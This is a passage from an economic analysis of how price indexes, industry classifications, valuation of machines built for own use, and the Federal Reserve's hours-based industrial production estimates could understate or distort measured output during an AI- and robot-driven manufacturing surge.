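That value of *δ*, for Intel's desktop processors between 2009 and 2010, comes from *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017). Byrne, Oliner and Sichel studied why the PPI for processors had almost stopped falling although the chips kept getting faster. They matched 177 Intel models to their scores on standard computing tests and ran the regression for each pair of neighbouring years. The table shows the average change in price per year.

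| Period | Producer Price Index | Hedonic index using test scores | Hedonic index using technical features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2004 | −48% | −42% | −41% |
| 2004–2009 | −26% | −46% | −18% |
| 2009–2013 | −6% | −42% | −14% |

The PPI went wrong because Intel changed how it set its list prices. Intel cut the price of every chip introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year of launch, so a matched-model index, which follows the prices of individual chips, captured the decline. Intel made such cuts to only about 20% of the chips introduced from 2010 to 2012. Better chips kept arriving at lower prices, with the average launch price falling 11% a year, but a matched-model index would show almost no change because each chip's own price hardly moved after launch. Byrne and colleagues could not tell whether Intel had stopped discounting older chips or had only stopped publishing the discounts.

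If dollar sales of chips had stayed constant from 2009 to 2013, deflating them by the PPI would show output growing by 6% a year, while deflating them by the preferred hedonic index would show it growing by 72% a year. After four years, the two estimates of output would differ by a factor of seven.

The last column of the table shows how hedonic methods can fail. After 2004 Intel could no longer raise clock speed without overheating its chips, so it improved performance by adding processing cores and redesigning them. A regression on technical features, including clock speed, missed most of this progress. In a surge, engineers would presumably redesign machines constantly, and a regression on the features that mattered last year could miss progress in the same way.

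The Federal Reserve switched the processor price index it uses for industrial production to a hedonic method, for the years after 2006, before BLS did the same for the PPI in January 2018. BLS's *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes* (2018) reports a first estimate of a 0.7% quarterly price rise. That estimate came from 81 observations and had a standard error of about six percentage points, so the true change could easily have been a fall or a rise of 10%. A later BLS paper, Adams and Sawyer's *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*, found that this simple form of regression suits such small samples because its results vary less, though it may be more biased. BLS's *PPI Modifies Hedonic Quality Adjustment for Microprocessors* (2024) shows that by 2024 the method also covered notebook and server processors, but it does not list the graphics processors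 that do most AI computing.

Byrne and colleagues concluded that their index would leave real GDP growth almost unchanged, because most processors go into other products and GDP counts only final products. The index would mainly change how much of that growth is attributed to each industry.

### Manufacturing growth without many more goods

The opposite mistake is to read a quality-adjusted figure as a count of goods. In *Measuring Manufacturing*, Houseman, Bartik and Sturgeon (2015) examined the apparent strength of American factories before the 2008 financial crisis. Real value added in manufacturing grew by 3.6% a year from 1997 to 2007, faster than the economy as a whole, but by 1.2% a year without computers and electronic products.

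Computers and electronics made up only 10 to 13% of manufacturing value added, but their measured real output grew by 22% a year. At a share of 11.5%, the industry contributed about 2.5 percentage points to manufacturing growth, and all other manufacturing industries contributed the remaining 1.1. The industry's measured growth came largely from falling price indexes. Between 1997 and 2011, the PPI fell by 36% a year for portable computers and 28% a year for desktops. Over a longer period beginning in 1997, the industry's value added rose by 45% in current dollars and by 699% after price adjustment, according to IndustryWeek's *No, American Manufacturing Isn't Really Booming*.

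Houseman and colleagues did not object to the adjustment itself, since a newer computer does the work of several older ones. But American factories were not making many more computers. The share of the world's personal computers assembled in the United States fell from 12% in 2001 to about 5% in 2012, and the US trade deficit in them reached $38 billion. American chip plants' capacity did grow by 4.2% a year from 2000 to 2013, but much more slowly than measured output and more slowly than capacity in Asia. The US share of world capacity fell from 19% to 13%.

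The effect on individual states was larger still. Oregon had the fastest-growing manufacturing sector in the country from 1997 to 2007, at 15.1% a year. Without computers and electronics, growth was 1.1% a year and Oregon ranked 25th.

This episode suggests that the national accounts can give a misleading signal of automation. American statistics showed rapid growth in real output alongside a steep fall in factory jobs, as one would expect if robots were taking over production, and many analysts concluded that automation had replaced the workers. But in computers and electronics, where employment fell by 39% after 1997, much of the measured growth came from better chip design, while assembly moved abroad.

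Moving production abroad can also inflate measured output. When a factory switches from an American supplier to a cheaper foreign one, price indexes tend to miss the saving because the American and foreign parts count as different products. The factory then seems to use fewer parts per unit, and the difference shows up as growth in its own production. Earlier work by Houseman and others estimated that this overstated real growth in manufacturing by up to 20% from 1997 to 2007. If automated factories appeared first in another country, cheap parts from them could make American manufacturing look healthier than it was.

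Houseman and colleagues recommended that agencies also publish manufacturing figures without the computer industry. These figures would help in judging a surge, because a rise spread across metals, machinery and chemicals is much harder to attribute to a single price index. Houseman told the Minneapolis Fed's magazine, fedgazette, that an error in one aggressively adjusted industry can distort the figures for all manufacturing and even for GDP.

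### How fast is AI output growing?

Artificial intelligence now poses the same problem on a larger scale. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey 2026) estimates US production of AI from 2023 to 2025. It covers computing services, meaning the running and training of AI models, so it does not directly measure the output of physical goods. But it shows how much estimates of output depend on the choice of price index when quality improves very quickly.

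Korinek and McKelvey estimate how many hours AI chips worked by dividing the projected power use of AI data centres by the power each type of chip draws. They multiply those hours by each type's hourly rental price, which they hold constant over time. This gives spending of $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, growth of 145% and 142%. Raw computing capacity, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, grew by a little over 210% a year. A separate estimate based on chip sales broadly agrees once they allow for its global coverage.

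Korinek and McKelvey then adjust for better software, assuming that companies split their computing evenly between running models for users (inference) and developing new ones (training), because no one publishes the actual split. For inference, they group AI models into tiers by test performance and track the cheapest price in each tier per million tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies charge. That price fell by about 97% a year. But newer models write longer answers, about 2.2 times as long each year, so the effective price fell by about 94% a year. For training, they use research showing that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds a year.

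On this basis, inference output grew by about 3,800% in 2024 and training output by 780%. Korinek and McKelvey report that total AI production grew by 2,290% in 2024 and 2,271% in 2025. They take the simple average of the two components' growth rates, which amounts to valuing output at the earlier year's prices. The Fisher formula that BEA uses for GDP would give about 1,750% in both years, which is still a rise of more than 18-fold.

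The price index accounts for most of this growth. The next table holds the 145% rise in spending fixed and varies only the assumed fall in price.

| Assumed fall in price per year | Growth in output over one year | Output after two years, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 145% | 6 times |
| 30% | 250% | 12 times |
| 94% | about 4,000% | about 1,700 times |

Korinek and McKelvey describe falls of 20 to 30% a year as outliers by the standards of statistical agencies, so a cautious official index would go no further than about the middle row. The last row roughly matches their estimate for inference.

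They also calculate "AI GDP", the value of AI services and new models minus the electricity and labour that the industry buys in. It reached about $250 billion in 2025. In 2023 dollars, that figure comes to $31 trillion, more than the whole US economy produced. Whelan described the same problem with chained-dollar levels for computers, but this case is more extreme. Real AI GDP grew by some 2,600% a year, or 744-fold between 2023 and 2025, while the industry's electricity bill, which is much closer to a physical quantity, rose about fivefold.

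Korinek and McKelvey calculate that, if the quality gains had passed fully into final products, they would have added two percentage points to US real GDP growth in 2024 and four in 2025. They present these figures as an upper bound. The Fisher formula roughly reproduces the 2024 figure. AI made up about 0.15% of GDP in 2023, so a 27-fold rise in its real output adds 3.9 points at 2023 prices but only about 0.3 points at 2024 prices. The Fisher index takes a geometric average of the two, which gives about 2 points. Most of the supposed boost therefore comes from valuing 2024 AI output at the much higher prices of 2023.

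The true effect was probably far below the bound. Businesses buy much of this AI to make other things, and a 16-fold fall in its price does not make their output, such as a law firm's advice, 16 times better. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that test scores may be a poor guide to economic value. Conversable Economist similarly notes that buyers may value extra speed and power less and less once a tool is good enough. Highfill and Samuels (2026) point out in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* that the US accounts have no line for AI, so the question of how to value its improvement does not yet arise in the official figures.

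### A slower estimate of AI prices

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much smaller fall in AI prices from January 2025 to July 2026. It uses 21,024 list prices and combines 4,605 test scores into a single scale of model capability. A matched-model index fell by 7% a year. A hedonic index, which compared prices at the same level of capability, fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. With spending growing by 145% a year, the matched-model index would imply that AI output grew by 163% a year, and the hedonic index would imply 308%.

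The matched-model index failed for the same reason as the PPI for processors. AI companies rarely cut the price of an existing model, but release a better one at a similar price. Half of the total fall in the hedonic index came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. Models already on sale contributed almost nothing in those months.

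Zhu's 40% is lower than Korinek and McKelvey's 94% partly because Zhu averages over all the models on sale, while Korinek and McKelvey track the cheapest model in each tier. But when Zhu followed the cheapest models above a fixed level of capability, their price fell by only 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level. The rest of the gap may reflect the different periods covered, since Zhu found no further fall between January and July 2026. Zhu also found no clear fall in the price of a completed task, though this was based on much thinner data.

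Zhu's result is sensitive to how the capability scale is built. Six of the ten tests that link older models to newer ones showed signs that their questions had leaked into the models' training data. Removing these tests barely changed the ranking of the models, but under one of Zhu's three statistical treatments it cut the estimated price fall from 59% a year to 32%. A hedonic index depends on how much better one model is than another, which a correct ranking does not show. Across all of Zhu's main variants, the estimated fall runs from 29% to 59% a year.

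Statistical agencies would face the same difficulty with robots. Buyers can measure steel by weight, but they would have to judge a robot by the tasks it can do, and there is no agreed scale for that. So two competent teams could publish very different growth rates for the same factories.

### Shortages in a building boom

Prices can also rise quickly, as they have for some goods that the data-centre boom has made scarce. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, report that prices have climbed for direct inputs such as memory chips, and that these increases, together with higher software prices, were large enough to raise headline inflation. Semafor's *AI investment increasingly shapes global economy* (2026) reported in June that buyers could expect memory prices to rise by another 40 to 50% in a single quarter.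 Apple raised the prices of some of its most popular products by roughly 20% and blamed data centres' demand for memory and storage, according to Madison365's *AI is making your life more expensive. Here's how*.

This resembles the early stage of Binder's forecast, in which machinery becomes more expensive before it becomes cheap. Statisticians then have to decide how much of each price rise reflects scarcity and how much reflects a better product. Suppose sales of memory chips rise from $100 million to $160 million while the price of an unchanged chip rises by 40%. Real output has grown by about 14%. If the manufacturer replaces the chip with a slightly better one in the same month, and BLS attributes the whole price rise to quality, measured output grows by 60%, even though most of that increase comes from the shortage.

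The opposite error is just as possible. Carollo and colleagues suggest that software prices may have risen partly because companies added AI features. If those features are worth the extra money, an index that ignores them overstates inflation and understates real output.

Hedonic regression helps because it can detect that buyers are paying more for the same performance. But it can overstate quality gains during shortages, because BLS values an upgrade at the current price of each feature. If memory doubled in price, the 1.5-gigabyte upgrade in the earlier example would count as $77 of extra quality instead of $39. An index of list prices also understates inflation if sellers withdraw discounts during a boom without changing their list prices, and the statistics then overstate output.

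During a boom, price errors could therefore make output appear to surge when it had not, and once prices began to collapse, they could hide a real surge. In either case, counting shipments of similar chips would show whether output had surged.

### Lessons from the productivity slowdown

Economists have looked before for large amounts of output missing from the statistics. When US productivity growth slowed after 2004, as smartphones and free online services spread, some suspected that the statistics had missed the gains. According to Korinek and McKelvey's summary, David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf (2016) and Chad Syverson (2017) found that the measurement errors were real but too small to explain the slowdown, and that the pattern across countries did not fit mismeasurement as the cause.

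A measurement error can explain a slowdown only if the error gets worse, because a constant error lowers measured growth equally before and after the slowdown. The processor price index became much less accurate after 2004, but this had little effect on measured GDP because most chips go into other products.

There are good reasons to expect the same of AI. Spending on it is still a small part of the economy, and much of it goes on services that businesses use up in making other products. Falling prices also keep AI's share of spending down, as they did for chips over decades. Korinek and McKelvey do not claim that errors in measuring AI greatly distort today's headline figures.

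They expect the future to be different because AI may come to replace workers. Better chips and free online services were useful only as far as people had time to use them, which limited their effect on the economy and therefore the size of any measurement error. AI that can do whole jobs, followed by robots that can do physical ones, would remove that limit. Buyers would then compare the price of AI with a worker's wages rather than with the price of last year's AI. The price of AI might stop falling or even rise, and growth in AI capacity could appear in GDP quite suddenly.

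This argument is plausible, but it depends on AI becoming a close substitute for labour, as Binder and Forethought also assume. It also complicates the use of the 94% price fall, because if AI prices stopped falling, the adjustment that produces growth above 2,000% would mostly disappear and ordinary price indexes would miss less.

The errors may not stay small for physical output, because a robot or machine tool that a factory buys is a final product, which GDP counts as investment, while a processor inside a laptop is an intermediate one. Suppose such machines made up 2% of spending, and their price index fell by 6% a year while their true price fell by 42%, as happened with processors. The statistics would then understate GDP growth by about one percentage point a year, or about five if the machines made up 10% of spending.

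## New products and output that is never sold

Price index errors affect only products that statisticians already track. Much of a surge would come from products they do not yet track, such as general-purpose robots. Manufacturers would also keep many of these robots to build more robots, so those robots would not appear in sales data.

GDP includes robots even if they have no category of their own, because their sales count toward total machinery sales. But nobody can tell from that total how fast robot sales are growing. Robots that are never sold are a more serious problem, because statisticians have to estimate their value.

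### When a robot gets a code

The United States, Canada and Mexico classify businesses with the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS). Each establishment, or single business location, gets a code for its main activity. The 2022 US version has 1,012 industries at its most detailed level, and the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews the list every five years. NAICS groups establishments by how they produce things, as OMB explained in the Federal Register (2024). A companion list, the North American Product Classification System, groups products by what buyers use them for, whoever makes them. In OMB's example, a doctor's office, a hospital and a walk-in clinic belong to different industries but all provide flu shots. Similarly, a car company, a machinery maker and an electronics firm might all sell robots, and only the product list would group those sales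 together.

Robots have no industry category of their own. Dorsett (2022), in *North American Industry Classification System (NAICS)*, listed "robot production, trade, and services" among the issues that the 2022 revision had left unresolved. Dorsett, a Census Bureau official, co-chaired the US committee that drafts revisions to the system. Makers of industrial robots share broad machinery categories with makers of other equipment. Home robots fit even less well. *Modeling Tomorrow*, IMPLAN's guide for users of its economic-modelling software, lists industrial robot manufacturing as the closest match for them.

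The 2027 revision seems unlikely to fill the gap. The Canadian version will add industries for electric-vehicle batteries and power storage but none for robots, according to Statistics Canada's *Revising the North American Industry Classification (NAICS) Canada 2022 Version 1.0* (2026). The agency also postponed its review of the category that contains data centres to the next revision, because Canadian research had only just begun. The US proposal mostly removes detail. The U.S. Women's Chamber of Commerce's *Take Action*, a campaign page from the summer of 2026, lists 46 industries, including electronic computers, mining machinery and gears, that the government wants to merge into broader ones. The only two it would split are in online media and consumer rentals. The chamber objects mainly because the mergers would change which firms qualify for government contracts. It also points out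 that merged industries no longer have their own federal data, which would matter to anyone watching for a surge in machinery output.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a robot industry. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites an international association's definition of a robot as a programmable mechanism that moves in at least two axes and carries out tasks with some autonomy. That definition describes what a robot does, but to get their own NAICS code, robot makers would have to show that they produce robots in a way clearly different from other industries. A plant that assembles motors, gears and circuit boards looks much like any other machinery plant.

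OMB also asks for evidence of an industry's size and growth, and for enough establishments that agencies can publish figures without revealing any one firm's business. It weighs the cost of the change and the break in older data series as well. According to its *What We Heard Report*, Statistics Canada judges a proposed industry by its revenue, expenses, value added and employment. These rules are sensible in ordinary times but would work poorly during a surge. Three companies with enormous automated plants would fail the confidentiality test and score close to zero on employment, even if their output were doubling every year.

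Political support does not necessarily speed up the creation of new industry classifications. A presidential order called for better measurement of biological manufacturing, and a federal working group recommended new classifications for it in September 2023. In August 2026 the National Corn Growers Association was still asking OMB for separate biomanufacturing codes, according to Biofuels Digest's *NCGA pushes for bio classifications in NAICS* (2026).

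### Twelve years from launch to full coverage

A general-purpose robot that went on sale in mid-2025 would have come too late to get its own industry code in 2027, because the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) stopped taking proposals in February 2025. The next chance is the 2032 revision, and surveys would adopt the new code slowly. OMB (2021) approved the 2022 codes in December 2021, and the Census Bureau (2024) first used them in its 2022 economic census. It plans to move most of its other surveys to them by the end of 2027. At the same pace, a robot code from 2032 would reach most surveys by the end of 2037, more than 12 years after the robot's launch. If robot output doubled every year, it would have grown more than 4,000-fold by then.

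Agencies can act sooner. The 2022 economic census asked factories whether they had robots and how much they spent on robotic equipment, and the Census Bureau published the answers in an experimental product, *Manufacturing Industrial Robotic Equipment*. These figures show which factories use robots, so they are a useful check on data from robot sellers.

Imports are easier to follow because customs codes already separate industrial robots from other machinery. But new kinds of robot can also wait years for their own customs codes. The next US tariff schedule takes effect in January 2028, according to SamSearch's *USITC Invites Feedback on Upcoming Harmonized Tariff Schedule Changes*. PolicyRisk's *Government Crowdsourcing How To Categorize Every Product On Earth* (2025) reports that proposals for the international revision after that are due by October 2027 and would take effect in 2033.

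### Getting into the surveys and the price sample

A product code is of little use until the companies that make the product answer surveys. The Annual Integrated Economic Survey replaced seven business surveys starting with survey year 2023. It is the only comprehensive yearly source on US business revenue and expenses, according to The Census Project's *FRN on the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (2026). The Census Bureau collects each year's answers during the following year.

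Statistical agencies usually find companies through their payrolls. The census questions on robots went to businesses with employees, and BLS picks producers from a list of employers. Almost any robot maker would have some staff, so agencies would miss few of them entirely, but a highly automated plant would look smaller than it is.

The product must also enter the Producer Price Index. BLS can record a price change only after it has collected two prices for the same product. Until then, BEA has to deflate robot sales with an index for a broader group of machinery. The table uses invented numbers for a robot whose price halves each year while output quadruples. It assumes that other machinery prices stay flat and that BLS collects its first robot price in year 3.

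| Year | Robots made | Price | Sales | Actual output (year 1 = 1) | Output if BLS never samples robots | Output if BLS samples them from year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | $200,000 | $200 million | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4,000 | $100,000 | $400 million | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 16,000 | $50,000 | $800 million | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 64,000 | $25,000 | $1,600 million | 64 | 8 | 16 |

Once the price enters the sample, the growth rate is right, since measured output and the number of robots both quadruple in year 4. The level stays too low by a factor of four unless BEA revises the earlier years, but the growth rate matters more for early warning. Even the column with no robot prices doubles every year, which would alarm anyone who could see it. In this example, the missing code therefore hinders early warning more than the missing price does.

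### How much growth do new products hide?

New-product bias is the error that arises when new goods enter the statistics late, or without any allowance for their initial benefit or early fall in price. The best-known estimate concerns mobile phones. American companies began selling mobile service in 1983, but BLS did not add it to the consumer price index until 1998. The economist Jerry Hausman calculated in 1999 that the delay had overstated official inflation in telephone services by about 2.3 percentage points a year, a result that Korinek and McKelvey cite as a precedent for AI. An error of that size lasting 15 years would leave the price index for telephone services about 40% too high.

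Philippe Aghion and colleagues looked for the same kind of error across the whole economy in *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (2019). When a product disappears, statisticians usually assume that its price would have moved in line with the products that survived. That is wrong if the product disappeared because a new company brought out something better. In that case, surviving producers should steadily lose market share, and the size of the loss shows how much better the newcomers are. The missed growth is roughly

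ln(*survivors' old share* ÷ *survivors' new share*) ÷ (*σ* − 1)

where *σ* measures how readily buyers switch between products. With *σ* at 4, the value Aghion and colleagues preferred, a 1.5% fall in the survivors' share implies about half a percentage point of missed growth.

"Missing Growth from Creative Destruction" estimates that official statistics missed about half a percentage point of growth a year in American businesses outside farming from 1983 to 2013. It uses the opening and closing of establishments to track new and departing products. Most of the missing growth came from hotels and restaurants rather than factories, and it did not increase much after 2005, so it could not explain the productivity slowdown.

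The error grows with the speed at which newcomers take market share from existing producers. Half a point would hardly matter in a surge, but if robot-run plants took a fifth of the market in one year, the same formula would give more than seven points of missed growth. A researcher who repeated the exercise would need sales figures, because market shares inferred from employment would miss plants with hardly any workers.

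### Why the first units are hardest to value

A new product has no earlier price. The standard solution in economic theory, which goes back to John Hicks, is to use the reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would have bought the product. The launch then counts as a price fall from the reservation price to the price the company charged.

Economists cannot observe the price at which sales of a new product would fall to zero, so they estimate how demand responds to price changes after launch and extend the curve to that point, well beyond their data. The launch of a robot that sells for $200,000 counts as an 80% price fall if the keenest buyer would have paid $1 million, but a 33% fall if that buyer would have paid $300,000. Economists cannot tell from sales records alone which figure is right, because the buyer pays $200,000 in either case.

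Early prices can mislead in other ways. The first units may be prototypes or come bundled with training and repairs, and a trial customer may pay much less than cost. Early prices can also be too high. Harrison's work on the 1926/27 prices showed that Soviet planners carried the high cost of small early batches into later output figures.

This matters little for GDP at first, because the first thousand robots are a tiny share of spending. It matters more for a robot index, which might start from a badly chosen first price. A government would lose very little by ignoring the initial benefit, provided the agency began collecting prices soon after launch.

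### Machines that a company keeps

If a company builds a machine for itself that will last more than a year, national accounts count it as both output and investment, as though the company had sold it to itself. The steel, electricity and parts used to make it are intermediate goods, so they net out of GDP, as the ore and steel did in the earlier example of value added.

If a single company owned the mine, the steelworks and the robot plant in that example, and kept the robot, it would make no sales. GDP should still rise by the robot's $120 price, but statisticians would have to estimate that figure.

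When a company builds machines for its own use, statisticians can value them at the market price if similar machines are on sale. Otherwise, they usually add up the costs of materials, wages and wear on equipment, plus a return for the owner. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, describe the same cost-based method for research and data that companies produce for their own use. Adding up costs works well enough for a workshop with human mechanics, because competition usually keeps prices fairly close to costs.

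Estimating output by deflating production costs with input prices works badly when productivity jumps. Suppose last year's robot took $4,000 of parts and this year's takes $2,000 because engineers simplified the design. A company that makes twice as many robots spends the same amount on parts as before. Statisticians who have no robot price deflate that spending by the price of parts, which has not changed, and find no growth. The method would count the extra robots correctly if the saving came from cheaper parts, since the parts price index would then fall.

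An automated company that supplies itself is the extreme case. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company has 100 machines worth $10,000 each, and each machine builds one more every year. The company produces its own ore and power, buys nothing, employs nobody and sells nothing. Its only costs are wear, at 10% of the machines' value a year, and the return that statisticians allow the owner, say another 10%. In the first year these costs total $200,000, which becomes the official value of the 100 new machines. Wear takes $100,000 off the value of the old ones, so the company starts the second year with 200 machines officially worth $1.1 million.

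| Year | Machines built | Official value, at cost | Value at $10,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $200,000 | $1 million |
| 2 | 200 | $220,000 | $2 million |
| 3 | 400 | $242,000 | $4 million |
| 4 | 800 | $266,000 | $8 million |
| 5 | 1,600 | $293,000 | $16 million |

Production of machines rises 16-fold over the period, while official investment rises by 46%. The official figure grows by 10% a year because statisticians assumed a 10% return, and it would do so however many machines the company built. The last column probably overstates the machines' value, since their price would fall if the company tried to sell 1,600 of them, but it shows how many there are, which is what a government would need to know.

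Real companies buy supplies from other companies. If this company bought $1,000 of steel and electricity for each machine, its bill would rise from $100,000 to $1.6 million, and its suppliers' sales to it would double every year. The more a robot company makes for itself, the less its growth will appear in other companies' accounts.

A survey could ask companies what they build for their own use, but the main annual survey is instead cutting questions about what they own. According to PolicyRisk's *Census Bureau Refreshes Business Money Quiz for 2026 Efficiency*, the 2026 version drops questions about depreciable assets, meaning equipment and buildings that lose value with age. The answers were one place where a growing stock of machines that companies built for themselves might have appeared.

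### AI that companies use themselves

AI services that businesses buy as inputs also net out of GDP, which is correct as long as the benefit shows up in what those businesses sell. This treatment becomes a problem when the service is free or a company's own systems do the work.

*Counting AI*, a policy proposal from the Brookings think tank, argues that companies record most spending on their own models, data and reorganisation as running costs. Measured productivity therefore looks weak while a company is adopting AI and strong once adoption is complete. In an industrial explosion, a manufacturer might spend a year having AI redesign its plants, with little effect on the statistics, and then expand suddenly.

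Coyle and Poquiz add that AI can produce software and designs at almost no cost, so statistics that value them at cost would record them as nearly worthless. They also warn that AI could reduce measured output by replacing work people used to pay for, such as when someone consults a chatbot instead of a doctor. Some service industries could therefore appear to shrink while the economy was changing quickly.

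### Proposals for better statistics

The 2025 System of National Accounts, the new international manual for compiling GDP, lists AI as a distinct type of software and recommends treating data as an asset. This should let countries publish AI investment separately. Coyle and Poquiz explain that the manual values data by adding up its production costs, which they consider a poor method but the most workable one for now. The value of training data depends on how good the resulting models are, and its cost is a weak guide to that. The AI category excludes robots, which statisticians already count with other equipment such as lathes and forklifts.

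Korinek and McKelvey propose a satellite account for AI, a supplementary official account that would bring together computing, new AI models and AI services without changing headline GDP. These activities are spread across dozens of industries in current statistics. BEA has already published a satellite account for the digital economy. To calculate AI GDP, Korinek and McKelvey treat all AI activity as if it took place on an island that trades with the rest of the economy. Chips and data centres come from off the island, so building them adds nothing to the island's GDP, and a robot factory would not be counted at all.

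Korinek and McKelvey's method starts from electricity use rather than sales, so it includes AI that companies give away or keep for themselves. It would have the same advantage for factories. Statisticians could draw the boundary around automated factories as well and track the ore and power going in. They would still have to value the machines that stay inside that boundary, which would take more guesses like Korinek and McKelvey's even split between training and inference.

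The Brookings proposal begins with an index of how heavily each industry and region uses generative AI. AI providers already count the tokens their models process, and the index would convert those counts into a common unit. It would require the providers' cooperation, technical standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and safeguards for customers' privacy, but most businesses would have no new forms to fill out. It would also be far more informative than current surveys, which mostly ask whether a firm uses AI at all. In December 2025, about 18% of American firms had used AI in the previous two weeks, as had 10 to 15% of firms in manufacturing and retail.

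A token count could give early warning that AI was taking over office work, or directing factory workers as Forethought expects. It would not measure the steel or machinery that resulted, and a company that ran its own models might not appear in the providers' figures. As a longer-term step, Brookings wants BEA to show spending on chips, data-centre equipment and cloud infrastructure separately, which would cover some of the physical investment in a surge. Brookings mentions robots only as future helpers with housework, whose work it would value in a separate household account.

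Coyle and Poquiz argue that if input-output tables had existed when steam power arrived, they would have shown rising quantities of steam engines and cotton but not the move to factories. Statisticians would have had to count new factories and urban textile workers to see that change. Their other suggestions include regular surveys of how workers spend their time, data on how long companies take to make things, and a register of AI businesses. Statistical offices would need new powers or agreements to obtain company data for these, and much of what companies know about their own processes is commercially sensitive.

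American agencies have started work on parts of this problem through two programmes, neither of which counts machines. The Department of Labor, with BLS, BEA and the Census Bureau, plans an AI Workforce Research Hub to study AI adoption, displaced workers and wages. According to PolicyRisk, the Census Bureau was due to share more of its business survey data with BEA from October 2026.

The economic census questions on robots come closest to capturing output that is never sold, because a factory with working robots appears in the results whether it bought or built them. Asking each plant every year how many robots it had built and installed would not require a new industry code or a price. It would add to the paperwork that the Census Bureau is trying to reduce, and the answers would still arrive a year later.

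## How monthly factory output is estimated

A robot without its own product code still counts toward the industrial production index, because the index covers all of manufacturing. The Federal Reserve publishes the index about two weeks after each month ends, so it is one of the first official measures in which a surge could appear. But for almost half of the index, by value, the Federal Reserve estimates monthly output from factory workers' hours rather than from counts of goods. Those hours would fall in a surge in which robots replaced workers.

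### Product counts and hours worked

The Federal Reserve's *Source and Description Tables* (2025) sort the index's 297 series into four types: monthly product data, quarterly product data, production-worker hours, and series that staff estimate until better data arrive. Staff prefer product data where available. The Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production Methodology* describes several kinds of product data. Staff measure cement in tons and petrol in barrels, and weight coal by its heat content. For construction machinery, they add up the numbers of crawlers, wheel loaders and similar vehicles, giving each type a fixed weight. For chips, medicines, cars and light trucks, they use detailed data on prices and quantities, so a shift towards more valuable models counts as more output.

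Counting is of little use for goods that differ greatly from one another. A month's count of nuclear submarines, for example, gives almost no information about how much work a shipyard did. For most such goods, staff rely on production-worker hours, which BLS collects in its monthly survey of employers. The survey covers the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, which is a single week for most factories.

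In the Federal Reserve's August 2026 release, product data account for 54% of the index by value added and production-worker hours for 44%. Staff estimate the remaining 2%. The hours data are available for the first estimate of each month, but many of the product data come later, so the Federal Reserve revises each month's figure five times. The table shows the percentage of the index that each source covers at each stage.

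| Estimate | Product data | Production-worker hours | Not yet received, so estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 33 | 44 | 22 |
| 2nd | 41 | 44 | 14 |
| 3rd | 48 | 44 | 8 |
| 4th | 51 | 44 | 5 |
| 5th and 6th | 54 | 44 | 2 |

When a product count is missing, staff usually start from the change in the industry's hours worked and add the recent trend in output per hour. The first estimate may therefore depend on hours for up to two-thirds of the index, although staff also draw on trade news and other evidence. This matters little in ordinary times, since the level of the index has changed by an average of 0.3% between the first and fourth estimates.

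The product counts would pick up part of a surge quickly. In Binder's forecast, output of primary metals doubles within months of full automation, and steel producers report their tonnage through a trade association. Primary metals make up only about 2.5% of the index, so a doubling would add about 2.5 points to the total, but the increase would be hard to miss in the industry's own figures. Machinery has more than twice the weight, at 5.5%, but its output is harder to count.

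### How hours become output

The Federal Reserve does not assume that an hour of work always produces the same amount. Its staff use annual surveys by the Census Bureau to work out how much each industry really made. They add the industry's value added to the cost of its materials, then divide by a price index to get real output. Comparing that figure with hours worked gives a correction factor, which staff extend forward to the months that no annual survey covers yet. In simplified form:

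estimated output = hours worked × output per hour in the last surveyed year × assumed growth in output per hour since then

Suppose that in the last surveyed year an industry's output index was 120 and its hours index was 100, so the factor, the ratio of output to hours, was 1.20. If staff expect output per hour to grow by 2% a year, the next year's factor is 1.224. If hours then fall to 95, estimated output is 95 × 1.224, or about 116. Staff take the year-to-year trend from the annual surveys and use hours to estimate output in the months between and after them.

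Estimating output from hours worked works well as long as output per hour changes slowly or follows a familiar pattern, but not when automation raises it suddenly. For example, a group of industries might make up 10% of the index and be measured entirely by hours. If robots double the group's output in one year while hours fall by 10%, and staff assume that output per hour grows by 2%, the estimate is 0.90 × 1.02 = 0.918 of the previous year's level, a fall of about 8%. Output actually rose by 100%, so estimated growth for the group is 108 percentage points too low. Because the group has a weight of 10%, this error lowers estimated growth in the total index by almost 11 points.

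If nothing else in industry changed, the index would fall by 0.8% when it should rise by 10%. If the value added in each unit of the group's output also halved, the gap would narrow to about eight points, because the index uses a version of the Fisher formula. The next table assumes constant prices and continues the example for three years, with output doubling and hours falling by 10% each year. Every index starts at 100.

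| Year | Group's actual output | Group's hours | Group's estimated output | True total index | Published total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 90 | 92 | 110 | 99 |
| 2 | 400 | 81 | 84 | 130 | 98 |
| 3 | 800 | 73 | 77 | 170 | 98 |

By the third year, industry would be producing 70% more than at the start, but the published index would show a mild slump. Factory employment would also be falling, so the two official series would seem to confirm each other.

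Hours might be a better guide to output in the earliest stage. Forethought expects AI-directed workers to raise output roughly tenfold, with a factor of about two coming from office workers moving into manual jobs. In industries measured by hours, the index would capture roughly that doubling but miss most of the rest, which comes from higher output per worker. Binder also thinks factory employment might rise during the initial boom. The index could then climb for a year or two and start falling just as robots began to take over the work.

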